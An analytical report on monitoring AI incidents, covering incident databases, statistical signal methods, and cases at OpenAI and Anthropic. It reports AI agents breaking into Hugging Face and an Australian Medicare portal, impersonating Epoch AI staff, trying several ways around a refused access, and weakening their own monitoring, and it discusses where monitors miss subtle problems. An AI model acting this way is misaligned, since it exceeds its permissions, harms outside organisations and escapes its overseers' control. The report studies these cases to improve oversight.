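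Such harm can also be too small for any one company to report. Suppose ten companies' pricing agents together cost each household €20 a month, or €2 per company. No company would see a serious incident in its own records, even though a million households would together lose €240 million a year. The computing threshold would also not help if the agents all ran on small models.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to cover harm that builds up over many events or arises between systems, and to let outsiders report it. The AI Office had already launched reporting channels for whistleblowers, companies that build on other developers' models and members of the public by early August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But these channels are for suspected violations by a particular provider,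 and systems can cause harm together without any provider breaking the law.

The July amendment postponed many duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, so the Commission has time to improve the guidance. A wider duty to report would produce more reports than staff could read closely, as in the simulation by the Commission's researchers. Companies could instead file very short reports of minor events, listing the time, the type of system and the other systems involved. Staff could then search for clusters across companies and investigate only those.

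## AI incident databases read as public-health surveillance

Public-health agencies have long had to look for clusters in incomplete reports. Many infected people never see a doctor, some cases reach the agency weeks late, and a frightening news story can send healthy people for tests. Records of harm from AI have similar problems, and some researchers now analyze them the same way.

### Three collections of cases

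A non-profit organisation runs the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms and near-harms from deployed AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. By mid-November 2026, these numbers had reached 1828.

How fast an incident database grows depends partly on what its editors look for. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reports that editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. He had counted 108 in an earlier roundup covering the three months to the end of January. The later count includes incidents he found by searching back through Kosovo's local press after noticing reports of AI-made videos around its election. Of the 25 incidents he grouped under political influence, 14 concern Kosovo. Someone who saw only the totals might mistake the effect of this search for a concentration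 of the world's political deepfakes in a country of under two million people.

The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, collects reports of AI incidents automatically. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 entries on 3 December 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service sorts some 150,000 articles a day into events, and language models pick out those in which AI caused harm (incidents) or plausibly could (hazards). Nine of the 17 newest entries in early December were hazards, including Elon Musk warning that AI might cause human extinction and the Greek prime minister telling students about deepfakes. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a story that returns to the news later will probably become a second event.

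The third collection, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 incidents taken from the AI Incident Database, so it isn't an independent count. A language model has labelled the incidents by cause, type of risk and severity. Severity would be useful for triage, but people don't agree on it. In a pilot described in the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated ten incidents separately. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Several models matched the experts' final, agreed ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but the experts' low agreement makes this a weak test.

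### Why the count goes up

Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose by 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. AI may have become more harmful, but people also used it more, journalists wrote about it more, and reporting a case may have become easier. One can write the count as a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

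Suppose that in one year use doubles, harm per use falls by a quarter, and the share of harm that gets recorded rises by half. Each use has become safer, but total harm has grown by 50% (2 × 0.75 = 1.5) and the count in the database has grown by 125% (2 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 2.25).

Waning press interest can also lower the incident count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, warns that public attention produces more reports, but that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is only weakly reassuring, because the share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

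Entries also differ in how many incidents they cover. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries represented 2 conversations and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025, presumably because a few of the later entries described patterns across many users. The count of entries therefore rose sixfold while the estimated count of conversations rose at least 5,000-fold, and neither increase measures how much the harm grew.

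Mengesha and colleagues prefer to estimate use and harm separately, then classify the problem by how the two are changing. For example, a problem is "escalating" if both use and harm per use are rising. If experts' plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100, they decline to classify the problem. An analyst who gets that result at least knows to spend time looking for usage data instead of reading more incident reports.

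### Six phases of an AI harm

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, argue that incident counts can't measure risk unless one also knows how widely people use the systems and how often they report harm. Governments had a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic and based decisions on broad phases, such as acceleration and decline. The researchers propose six phases for a type of AI incident. The table's last column simplifies the rules they used to assign a month of data to a phase.

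| Phase | What it means | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case | No incidents |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases, very few for the amount of use | Low and rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Cases grow faster than use | Rising, at any level |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Cases stay at a high rate | High, not rising |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but fewer and milder | Middling, not rising |
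| Rare, mitigated | Few and mild cases, with working controls | Low, not rising |

Before applying the rules, an analyst corrects the incident count for late reports, divides it by a measure of use and adjusts for media attention. The result is "high" or "low" relative to the average for that incident type. For self-driving cars, the cut-offs were 0.3 standard deviations above and below that average.

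The first two phases may need only passive scanning for news. The rapid expansion phase and the endemic, unmitigated phase need investigators immediately. A harm can return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working, so harms in the mitigated phases still need an occasional check.

The rules are less clear than the phases. A low but rising monthly count fits both "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", which call for opposite amounts of attention. The rules also don't measure mitigation, so a harm that levelled off because reporters lost interest would look the same as one that engineers had fixed, unless the adjustment for media attention corrected for the drop in reporting.

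The advice for the first phase is also risky for the most serious dangers. An irreversible loss of control would stay in "no evidenced occurrence", with only passive scanning, until it happened, because the phase reflects how often a harm occurs and not how bad the first case could be. Abraham and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting fixed safety rules for critical infrastructure and vulnerable people.

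### A test against California's crash reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test the method because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues applied the six phases separately to the state's collision reports and to cases from the AI Incident Database, which held 75 self-driving incidents from 2014 to early 2025.

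The two sources gave the same phase in about 13 of 85 months, or 15.3%, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in 46 of those months, although California recorded at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the sources agreed 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Late reporting didn't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months gave no significant correlation.

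The comparison was somewhat unfair to the database because its cases included Teslas with a human supervising and cars outside California, which the state's reports would not normally cover. Even so, the result counts heavily against assigning phases automatically from press reports, as the researchers also concluded.

The researchers recommend that a panel of experts read the incidents and judge the phase. To show how this could work, they chose three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo, in February 2016; the arrival of its rival Cruise, in June 2022; and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident, in October 2023. Cruise's arrival came six months after a shift in California's official collision data, and its withdrawal came two months after another. But the researchers chose these events themselves and had the official data for comparison, so the test was not blind. A better test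 would give the press reports to outside experts who had never seen the official data.

Adjusting for mileage also changed the apparent trend. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of press-reported incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall. The fall could easily be due to chance, since a trend that large would appear about 27% of the time if nothing had changed. A few dozen incidents are too few to show much, even with a good measure of use.

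There is no official record of deepfake cases or use, so Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub. Adjusted for estimated use, the 296 recorded incidents showed a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The six-phase rules label the period since then "endemic, mitigated". A simpler three-phase version labels it "endemic, unmitigated", which Abraham and colleagues preferred because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. Their choice is sensible, but the data were not enough to determine the label, which decides whether investigators start work immediately.

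A regulator who correctly identifies the phase of a case type may not know where an hour of monitoring would do the most good. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended its tests at once. By contrast, no company can recall a deepfake program that thousands of anonymous users have copied, so a case type that is spreading fast can still have a low h in the rule p × Δd × h.

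### How drug regulators manage without knowing use

Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to drug regulators, who often don't know how many people took the drug. Analysts therefore compare reports with other reports, as Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) explain in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*. If one side effect makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports, analysts call that combination of drug and side effect a signal, a narrower use of the word than in AI monitoring.

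The same method would work for AI. In an invented example, 30 of the 300 reports about system A concern one kind of harm, compared with 100 of the 4,000 reports about all other systems:

(30 ÷ 300) ÷ (100 ÷ 4,000) = 10% ÷ 2.5% = 4

The harm's share of reports is four times as large for system A as for the other systems combined. Tan and colleagues print a formula that instead divides system A's share of reports about this harm (30 of 130) by its share of all other reports (270 of 4,170), which gives about 3.6.

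Some of the unknowns cancel out in a ratio. If twice as many people used system A, it would probably receive about 60 reports of this harm and 600 in total, and the ratio would still be 4. The ratio would also stay the same if its users complained twice as readily about everything. Chance is also unlikely to explain the ratio, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7 to 5.9. With a tenth as many reports, it would run from about 1.2 to 14.

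Publicity about only one harm doesn't cancel out of the ratio. Suppose 7 of system A's 277 reports concern this harm. That is 2.5%, the same share as for other systems, so the ratio is 1. Then a newspaper runs a story about system A and this harm, and 23 more users recognise their own experience and report it. System A now has 30 such reports out of 300, or 10%, and the ratio is 4. All 23 new reports may be true, but users of other systems may have suffered the harm just as often and not reported it because no story prompted them to.

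A database can itself add to the publicity. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" on its blog. Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Readers of that article may have sent in more cases, which would have appeared to confirm its claim.

The ratio can also miss a real problem. If 900 people complained about system A's wrong answers, the original harm would make up 30 of 1,200 reports, and the ratio would drop to 1. The ratio would also stay near 1 if every AI system caused the harm equally often, however common the harm became. This second case matters because many AI products run on the same few models and may share their faults.

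Anyone who calculates enough ratios will find some that are high by chance. Fifty systems and 24 kinds of harm make 1,200 pairs to check. If each pair had a 2.5% chance of looking unusually high when nothing was wrong, about 30 would be false alarms.

A ratio of 4 is therefore a good reason to spend a few hours investigating system A, but a poor reason to ban it. Investigators could first check whether the reports arrived after a news story. They could then ask several developers for random samples of conversations and have reviewers look for the harm without knowing which system produced each conversation. American drug regulators have a similar second source of data, Sentinel, which uses health insurance claims. For a very rare harm, the samples would have to be huge, so developers might need to search their full records instead.

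### Different labels and missing near misses

These methods depend on people classifying similar cases the same way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds no standard classification for AI incidents. The AI Incident Database offers several, but no one has applied any of them to every case. If half of system A's 30 reports were filed under a different heading, the ratio of 4 would fall to 2.

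Definitions of an incident also differ. The AI Incident Database accepts near-harms, while the OECD classifies them as hazards rather than incidents. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. It is also unclear whether to count the same failure in a thousand households as one incident or a thousand.

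*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also notes that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but that no such system is in wide use for AI. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives aviation's confidential reporting system as a mature example. The OECD's hazard category is a poor substitute because it groups useful near misses with items like Musk's warning. In December, those near misses included cyberattacks on two Greek ministries that defenders had stopped in time.

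Near misses can show where a fault lies. Suppose a bank's AI agent makes 5 harmful payments one year and 10 the next. It may have made 100 mistakes the first year and 200 the second, with staff catching 95% each time. Or it may have made 100 both years, with staff catching 95 the first year and 90 the second. The bank should fix the agent in the first case and the staff checks in the second, but to tell the cases apart it has to count the mistakes staff caught as well as the harmful payments.

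Companies have an obvious reason to keep near misses private, so Abraham and colleagues suggest protecting those that disclose them from some legal liability. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and treats voluntary channels and mandatory thresholds as suited to different circumstances. A voluntary, confidential channel seems better for near misses, since a company can easily overlook one it would rather not report.

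A company that keeps good records may still hold only part of the evidence, because a model's developer, host and application provider can each see different signs of the same incident. Automated monitoring doesn't fill the gap; *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. New laws will bring more reports to governments, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports in the EU go to different authorities with no duty to combine or publish them, and that California and New York don't require publication either.

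### Harms that make no news

News coverage usually depends on an event, and some harms never produce one. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three public databases. According to the paper, growing dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems are probably undercounted because they build up slowly. None of the cases includes a child's own account. Press reports also tend to miss thinly spread harms, like the pricing agents' small overcharges.

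Other cases stay secret because everyone who knows about them prefers not to report them. In late October 2026, AI agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit flaws in the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. The AI Incident Database could list the case because Epoch published a report about it. A company more worried about its reputation might have fixed its website without disclosing the incident.

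Press coverage also focuses more on some companies and countries than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built on media reports overrepresent large, English-speaking AI firms. Of the companies it discusses, only Alphabet is linked to more incidents than OpenAI, but both have enormous numbers of users. An analyst who ranked companies by incident count would give the most attention to the best-known ones and might never look at a small developer whose users report problems in Albanian.

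Slow harms, secret incidents and harms that have never happened need different monitoring methods, because more analysts reading the same news would not find them. Researchers could track slow harms by surveying the same group of users every few months and comparing heavy users with light ones. Regulators could look for secret incidents through confidential reporting and inspections of company logs. Any warning of harms that have never happened has to come from tests and indicators.

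## OpenAI's alerts: what reaches a human reviewer and what reaches the police

AI companies' logs contain incidents that never make the news, and AI programs can now read far more of those logs than people can. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it uses AI to monitor its internal coding agents, which write and edit software for its staff. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use. It gives suspicious sessions a category and a severity level, then sends them to human reviewers.

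Over five months, OpenAI's monitor scanned tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 produced moderate-severity alerts, many of them from tests in which OpenAI deliberately provoked bad behaviour. No real session reached the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as an agent scheming coherently.

If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the monitor raised one moderate alert for every 30,000 sessions. At 20 minutes per alert, one person could keep up with all 1,000 alerts in about 15 hours a week. Reading all 30 million sessions at that speed would take 10 million hours, or a year's work for about 6,000 people. The invented detector at the start of this report produced 30 times as many alerts per session. OpenAI seems to have almost eliminated the shortage of reading time for these logs.

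The alerts were also useful. In one case, an agent was refused access and tried several ways around the restriction before complying. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less common but did not end them.

A low number of alerts can also mean that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real use. The monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI says the test is easier than real use in several ways. Less than 0.1% of sessions, mostly on custom or local setups, aren't covered by the monitor. That could still be almost 30,000 sessions out of 30 million, or 30 times the number of alerts.

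### Catching everything employees had reported

OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. This sounds like very good recall. One way to check is *capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch already have marks. With two lists of problems in place of two catches, the estimate is:

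total ≈ first count × second count ÷ overlap

Suppose a monitor finds 100 real problems, employees report 50, and 25 are on both lists. The monitor caught half of the problems that employees reported, so it presumably caught half of all problems, and the total is about 200. The two lists contain 125 different problems, so about 75 are on neither.

In OpenAI's case, the overlap equals the employees' count, so the two cancel out and the estimated total equals the number of problems the monitor found. This implies that the monitor missed nothing, but the estimate is unreliable if employees made only a few reports. By the calculation behind the 3/n rule, a monitor that catches all of 5 reported problems could still be missing up to 45% of such problems, at 95% confidence. If it catches all of 20, it could be missing up to 14%.

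Even thousands of employee reports would not fix another weakness. The formula assumes that a problem one detector notices is no more likely than any other to be noticed by the second. In practice, both will tend to notice whatever is obvious. In this invented example, employees notice only obvious problems:

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Found by the monitor | 200 | 80 | 280 |
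| Reported by employees | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| On both lists | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The formula gives 280 × 40 ÷ 40 = 280, so the monitor appears to have found every problem, even though it missed 720 of the 1,000.

A second detector would be more informative if it worked differently from the first. Records of which outside computers an agent contacted might reveal problems that are hard to see in its written reasoning. OpenAI could also plant a known number of subtle problems and count how many the monitor finds. It already does something like this in its deliberate tests, and the results for each kind of problem would be better evidence of the monitor's recall than the comparison with employees is.

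### An alert that staff read and set aside

The system OpenAI described in March covered coding agents in everyday use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were being evaluated, and Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents ran without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity.

OpenAI staff saw warning signs anyway. An internal team noticed that models under test had reached the open internet by 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a second warning on 27 June, when a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board as they moved through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals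 could have led it to respond sooner.

People had already read the June alert and traced its cause, so more readers would not have helped. A rule written in advance might have helped, such as one requiring staff to pause any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission until someone explained how it got access. OpenAI would have lost some time to unnecessary pauses, but the on-call staff would not have had to judge the danger during an incident.

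OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and all evaluations of its most advanced models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring. Programs first look for patterns in a model's internal activity, then other models examine its reasoning and use of tools. AI investigators can read the full record and decide whether a person needs to see it.

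When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before the breach. This was a fairly easy test, because the designers already knew about the incident. A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running. Agents have sometimes weakened the monitoring, so developers need to check that the monitoring still works.

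Using AI to read records takes a lot of computing power. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has gone back through old records for incidents it missed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, and at $1.30 to the pound, it would use up the annual budget of Britain's equality regulator in about six weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* reported in September that the review would take a few more months, so even OpenAI has to choose which records to read first.

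The search also creates work for people. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Someone at each one presumably had to work out what had happened and whether anything needed fixing. A company that can afford AI readers can end its shortage of reading time, but it still needs people to decide what an alert means and act on it.

### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

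OpenAI monitors ChatGPT users and sends some cases to human reviewers, who decide whether to tell the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, but they found no "credible and imminent planning", the standard for referring a case to the police. CP24 (2026) reports that the account had raised concerns about possible violent intentions, but that OpenAI had not specified what the user wrote.

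About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a public appeal by the law firm Edelson for OpenAI to disclose what it knew. Edelson is not a neutral source, but OpenAI confirms that staff considered a referral. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police about the banned account.

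The program raised an alert and people read it, but the case did not meet the standard for referral to the police. That standard is hard to meet from conversations alone, because someone planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, the method or the date. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible for this reason and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI would refer the same account today. It also promised Canada a direct contact for the police and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

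According to the letter, OpenAI began working with the experts "several months ago", so it probably changed at least some of the criteria before the shooting. If so, staff might have caught this case by applying the new criteria to accounts they had already reviewed under the old ones. The letter doesn't mention any such check, which would have taken relatively little work because the automated system had already found the accounts and people had read them.

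The user evaded the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the RCMP announced her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). O'Leary promised better detection of people who return after a ban.

### How likely is likely enough to call the police

A simple rule can show what a referral standard implies. Let p be the probability that a person will commit serious violence, F the cost of referring someone harmless and M the cost of failing to refer someone dangerous. If a referral always prevents the violence, the expected cost of referring is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of not referring is pM. Referring is better when

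p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false referral, the line is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. A reviewer who waits until violence is 10% likely is acting as though a miss were only 9 times as bad. Few people would defend that figure for a mass shooting, but the line also depends on what the police can do and how much harm a false referral causes:

| Assumptions | Refer above |
|---|---|
| A miss is 999 times as bad, and referral always prevents the violence | 0.1% |
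| The same, but referral prevents it only one time in ten | 1% |
| Referral always works, but a false referral is ten times as harmful as first assumed | 1% |
| Referral works one time in ten, and a false referral is ten times as harmful | 9% |

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A person who has only written something alarming may not have committed a crime, and a police visit may change nothing. These are reasons to set a higher threshold for referring users to the police, but the people who set it should be able to say roughly how often they expect a referral to help.

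F includes harm to people who did nothing wrong. Of every 1,000 people exactly at the 0.1% line, 999 would not commit serious violence. Some would be writing fiction or expressing anger they would never act on. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail, in a statement that Edelson cites, that referring people too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Users who feared a police visit might also stop telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts, and ChatGPT could then no longer direct them to help. This harm is easy to overlook because it affects people OpenAI never refers.

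Police capacity matters too. Suppose 20,000 accounts a year are above the line and 100 of the users are dangerous. At five hours per referral, the police would need 100,000 hours a year, the work of more than 60 full-time officers. If they had only 10,000 hours, they could check a tenth of the referrals and would have to choose which ones, probably with less information than OpenAI's reviewers had. Each extra false referral could then delay the check on a dangerous user, so F rises as OpenAI sends more. OpenAI could reduce this problem by ranking its referrals and giving its reasons for each one.

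A less intrusive first step would reduce F. For example, a police specialist could check a referral against existing records before deciding whether to send anyone. The direct contact that OpenAI promised might make this easier, although searching police records also intrudes on the person's privacy.

The old standard required imminent danger, which doesn't fit the rule well. People often abandon distant plans, so a lack of urgency may justify a lower p. But the police have more time to prevent an attack that is months away, so requiring imminence can rule out a referral when it would be most useful.

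### The Medicare breach and 83 days of silence

Telling an organisation that an AI agent has broken into its computers is usually an easier decision, because a false warning takes up some of its security staff's time but doesn't send police to anyone's home. OpenAI still took almost three months to notify Australia of a breach in June 2026.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's explanation. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the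 portal held statistics about healthcare use, not patients' medical histories, and that the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

Documents released to the Australian parliament show where the time went. The dates below are Australian and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Date | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaches the portal | |
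| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the security flaw exists | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 4 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days and the Australian government for 9. For most of the first 54 days, neither knew about the breach. OpenAI found it in a review of old records that it started after the Hugging Face incident. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

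The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister during that time, on 1 September, and the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia.

The extra time didn't produce a reliable account either. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for its response in a public statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The extracts Gibson reproduces from that statement, however, list credentials among the things the model retrieved.

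The referral rule also applies to this kind of warning. If leaving a flaw unreported for a month does 19 times as much harm as asking an agency to check a false report, the company should send a warning once the chance of a real flaw exceeds 5%. That chance must have been well above 5% when OpenAI's security team recorded the breach in August. Until Services Australia heard about the flaw, the agency had no reason to fix it, and someone else could have found and used it.

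The agency could also have responded faster. OpenAI had emailed an address for public tips, which staff checked once a day and which tended to attract hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email waited only about 36 hours, so checking the inbox every hour would have saved less than two of the 92 days. A direct call to the agency's security team might have saved more, because staff would have known at once that the report was not a hoax.

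Six days after its email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting outside organisations go on a "Slow Track", which allows a delay for security reasons. Delaying publication is reasonable while a flaw is unfixed, but the affected organisation needs a private warning immediately, because it may be the only one that can fix it.

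Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had only some of the facts. The company now promises to notify those affected immediately and give regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It also says it would support a legal duty to report such incidents.

A later case suggests that OpenAI now notifies authorities faster. When it discovered that its agents had accessed non-public data about bushfires on a New South Wales government site, it told the authorities after a 48-hour review, according to El Balad's *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها*. A 48-hour review in August would have cut the Medicare delay from 83 days to about 56. To cut it much further, OpenAI would have had to detect the breach in June, while the model was still running.

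## Anthropic's unchecked channels in 2025 and 2026

A developer can catch a breach in progress only if it is monitoring the model at the time. In 2026 Anthropic discovered two large gaps in its monitoring. Contractors had used its models for eleven months on platforms without the filters meant to prevent help with biological weapons. These platforms were an *unmonitored channel*, a route through which people or models can act without any check. Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic reviewed some of these tests, but usually only a sample, and only after they had finished.

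### Eleven months without filters

Contractors help train Anthropic's models by talking to them and rating their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic introduced its biological-weapons filters in May 2025, but they did not run on the contractors' platforms until April 2026.

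A single setting, meant for internal use, had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged messages. Two safeguards that depend on the same setting give little more protection than one. If the recording had stayed on, staff might have noticed within days that dangerous requests were getting through.

In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of someone using its models to make known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Its listed protections included real-time filters and manual vetting of users exempt from them. The contractors were exempt in practice, but outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a small group with few resources.

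Anthropic later admitted that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in the February report. The list of risk sources had determined what anyone would examine, as an organising assumption does in intelligence work. Analysing the filters more carefully would not have helped, because they worked where they were running. Anthropic now says the risk in February was low rather than very low.

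In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors were using models on the same platforms without permission. One was Mythos Preview, the model from Project Glasswing, which had been exposed for about two weeks without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so almost all of the delay was in detecting it.

### Looking back through 133 million exchanges

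Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them after discovering the filter gap. It had the model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
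| Deliberate tests of the models' safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have been useful for either legitimate research or weapons. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

Reading the 62 unexplained transcripts first was sensible. Reading only 30 of the deliberate tests is harder to justify. Anthropic itself concluded that a dangerous person could probably have got a job as a tester, so a transcript labelled "test" wasn't necessarily harmless. If staff drew the 30 from the 378 flagged tests and found nothing wrong, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be real misuse, at 95% confidence. Reading the other 348 at 20 minutes each would have taken one person 116 hours, or about three weeks,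 which is little time when the possible harm is a biological weapon.

The unflagged transcripts matter more, because there were so many of them. Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's long commentary on the August 2026 edition, mentions a sample of them. If nobody sampled them, nobody can estimate from the search how much Sonnet 5 missed.

Even a clean random sample would have proved less than one might hope. By the 3/n rule, the number of dangerous exchanges that could remain is about 133 million × 3/n:

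| Random exchanges checked, all clean | Dangerous exchanges that could remain |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1.33 million |
| 3,000 | 133,000 |
| 30,000 | 13,300 |
| 4 million | 100 |

Reviewing 4 million exchanges at a minute each would take about 67,000 hours, and the result would still be consistent with 100 dangerous exchanges. Sampling people instead of exchanges has the same problem, because the main worry was always a few dangerous people. If one of 50,000 contractors was dangerous, staff would have to check 47,500 of them to have a 95% chance of including that person.

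Sampling the riskiest group more heavily would help here too. Suppose a search for biological terms picks out 1% of the exchanges, or 1.33 million. If staff checked 3,000 of these and found none that were dangerous, no more than about 1,330 dangerous exchanges could remain in that group. That limit is a hundredth of the one from a simple random sample of the same size, but it would not cover the other 99% of exchanges.

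Anthropic may also have already had the data to test Sonnet 5. Contractors had deliberately written dangerous requests, and Anthropic could count how many of their test transcripts involved biological weapons. If Sonnet 5 flagged 378 of those transcripts, its recall on them would be about 95% with 400 in total, but only 38% with 1,000. Testers may write more obvious requests than a real attacker would, so even a high score would call for some caution.

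### A fast search and a missing set of transcripts

Anthropic found the second gap because of OpenAI. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened next:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
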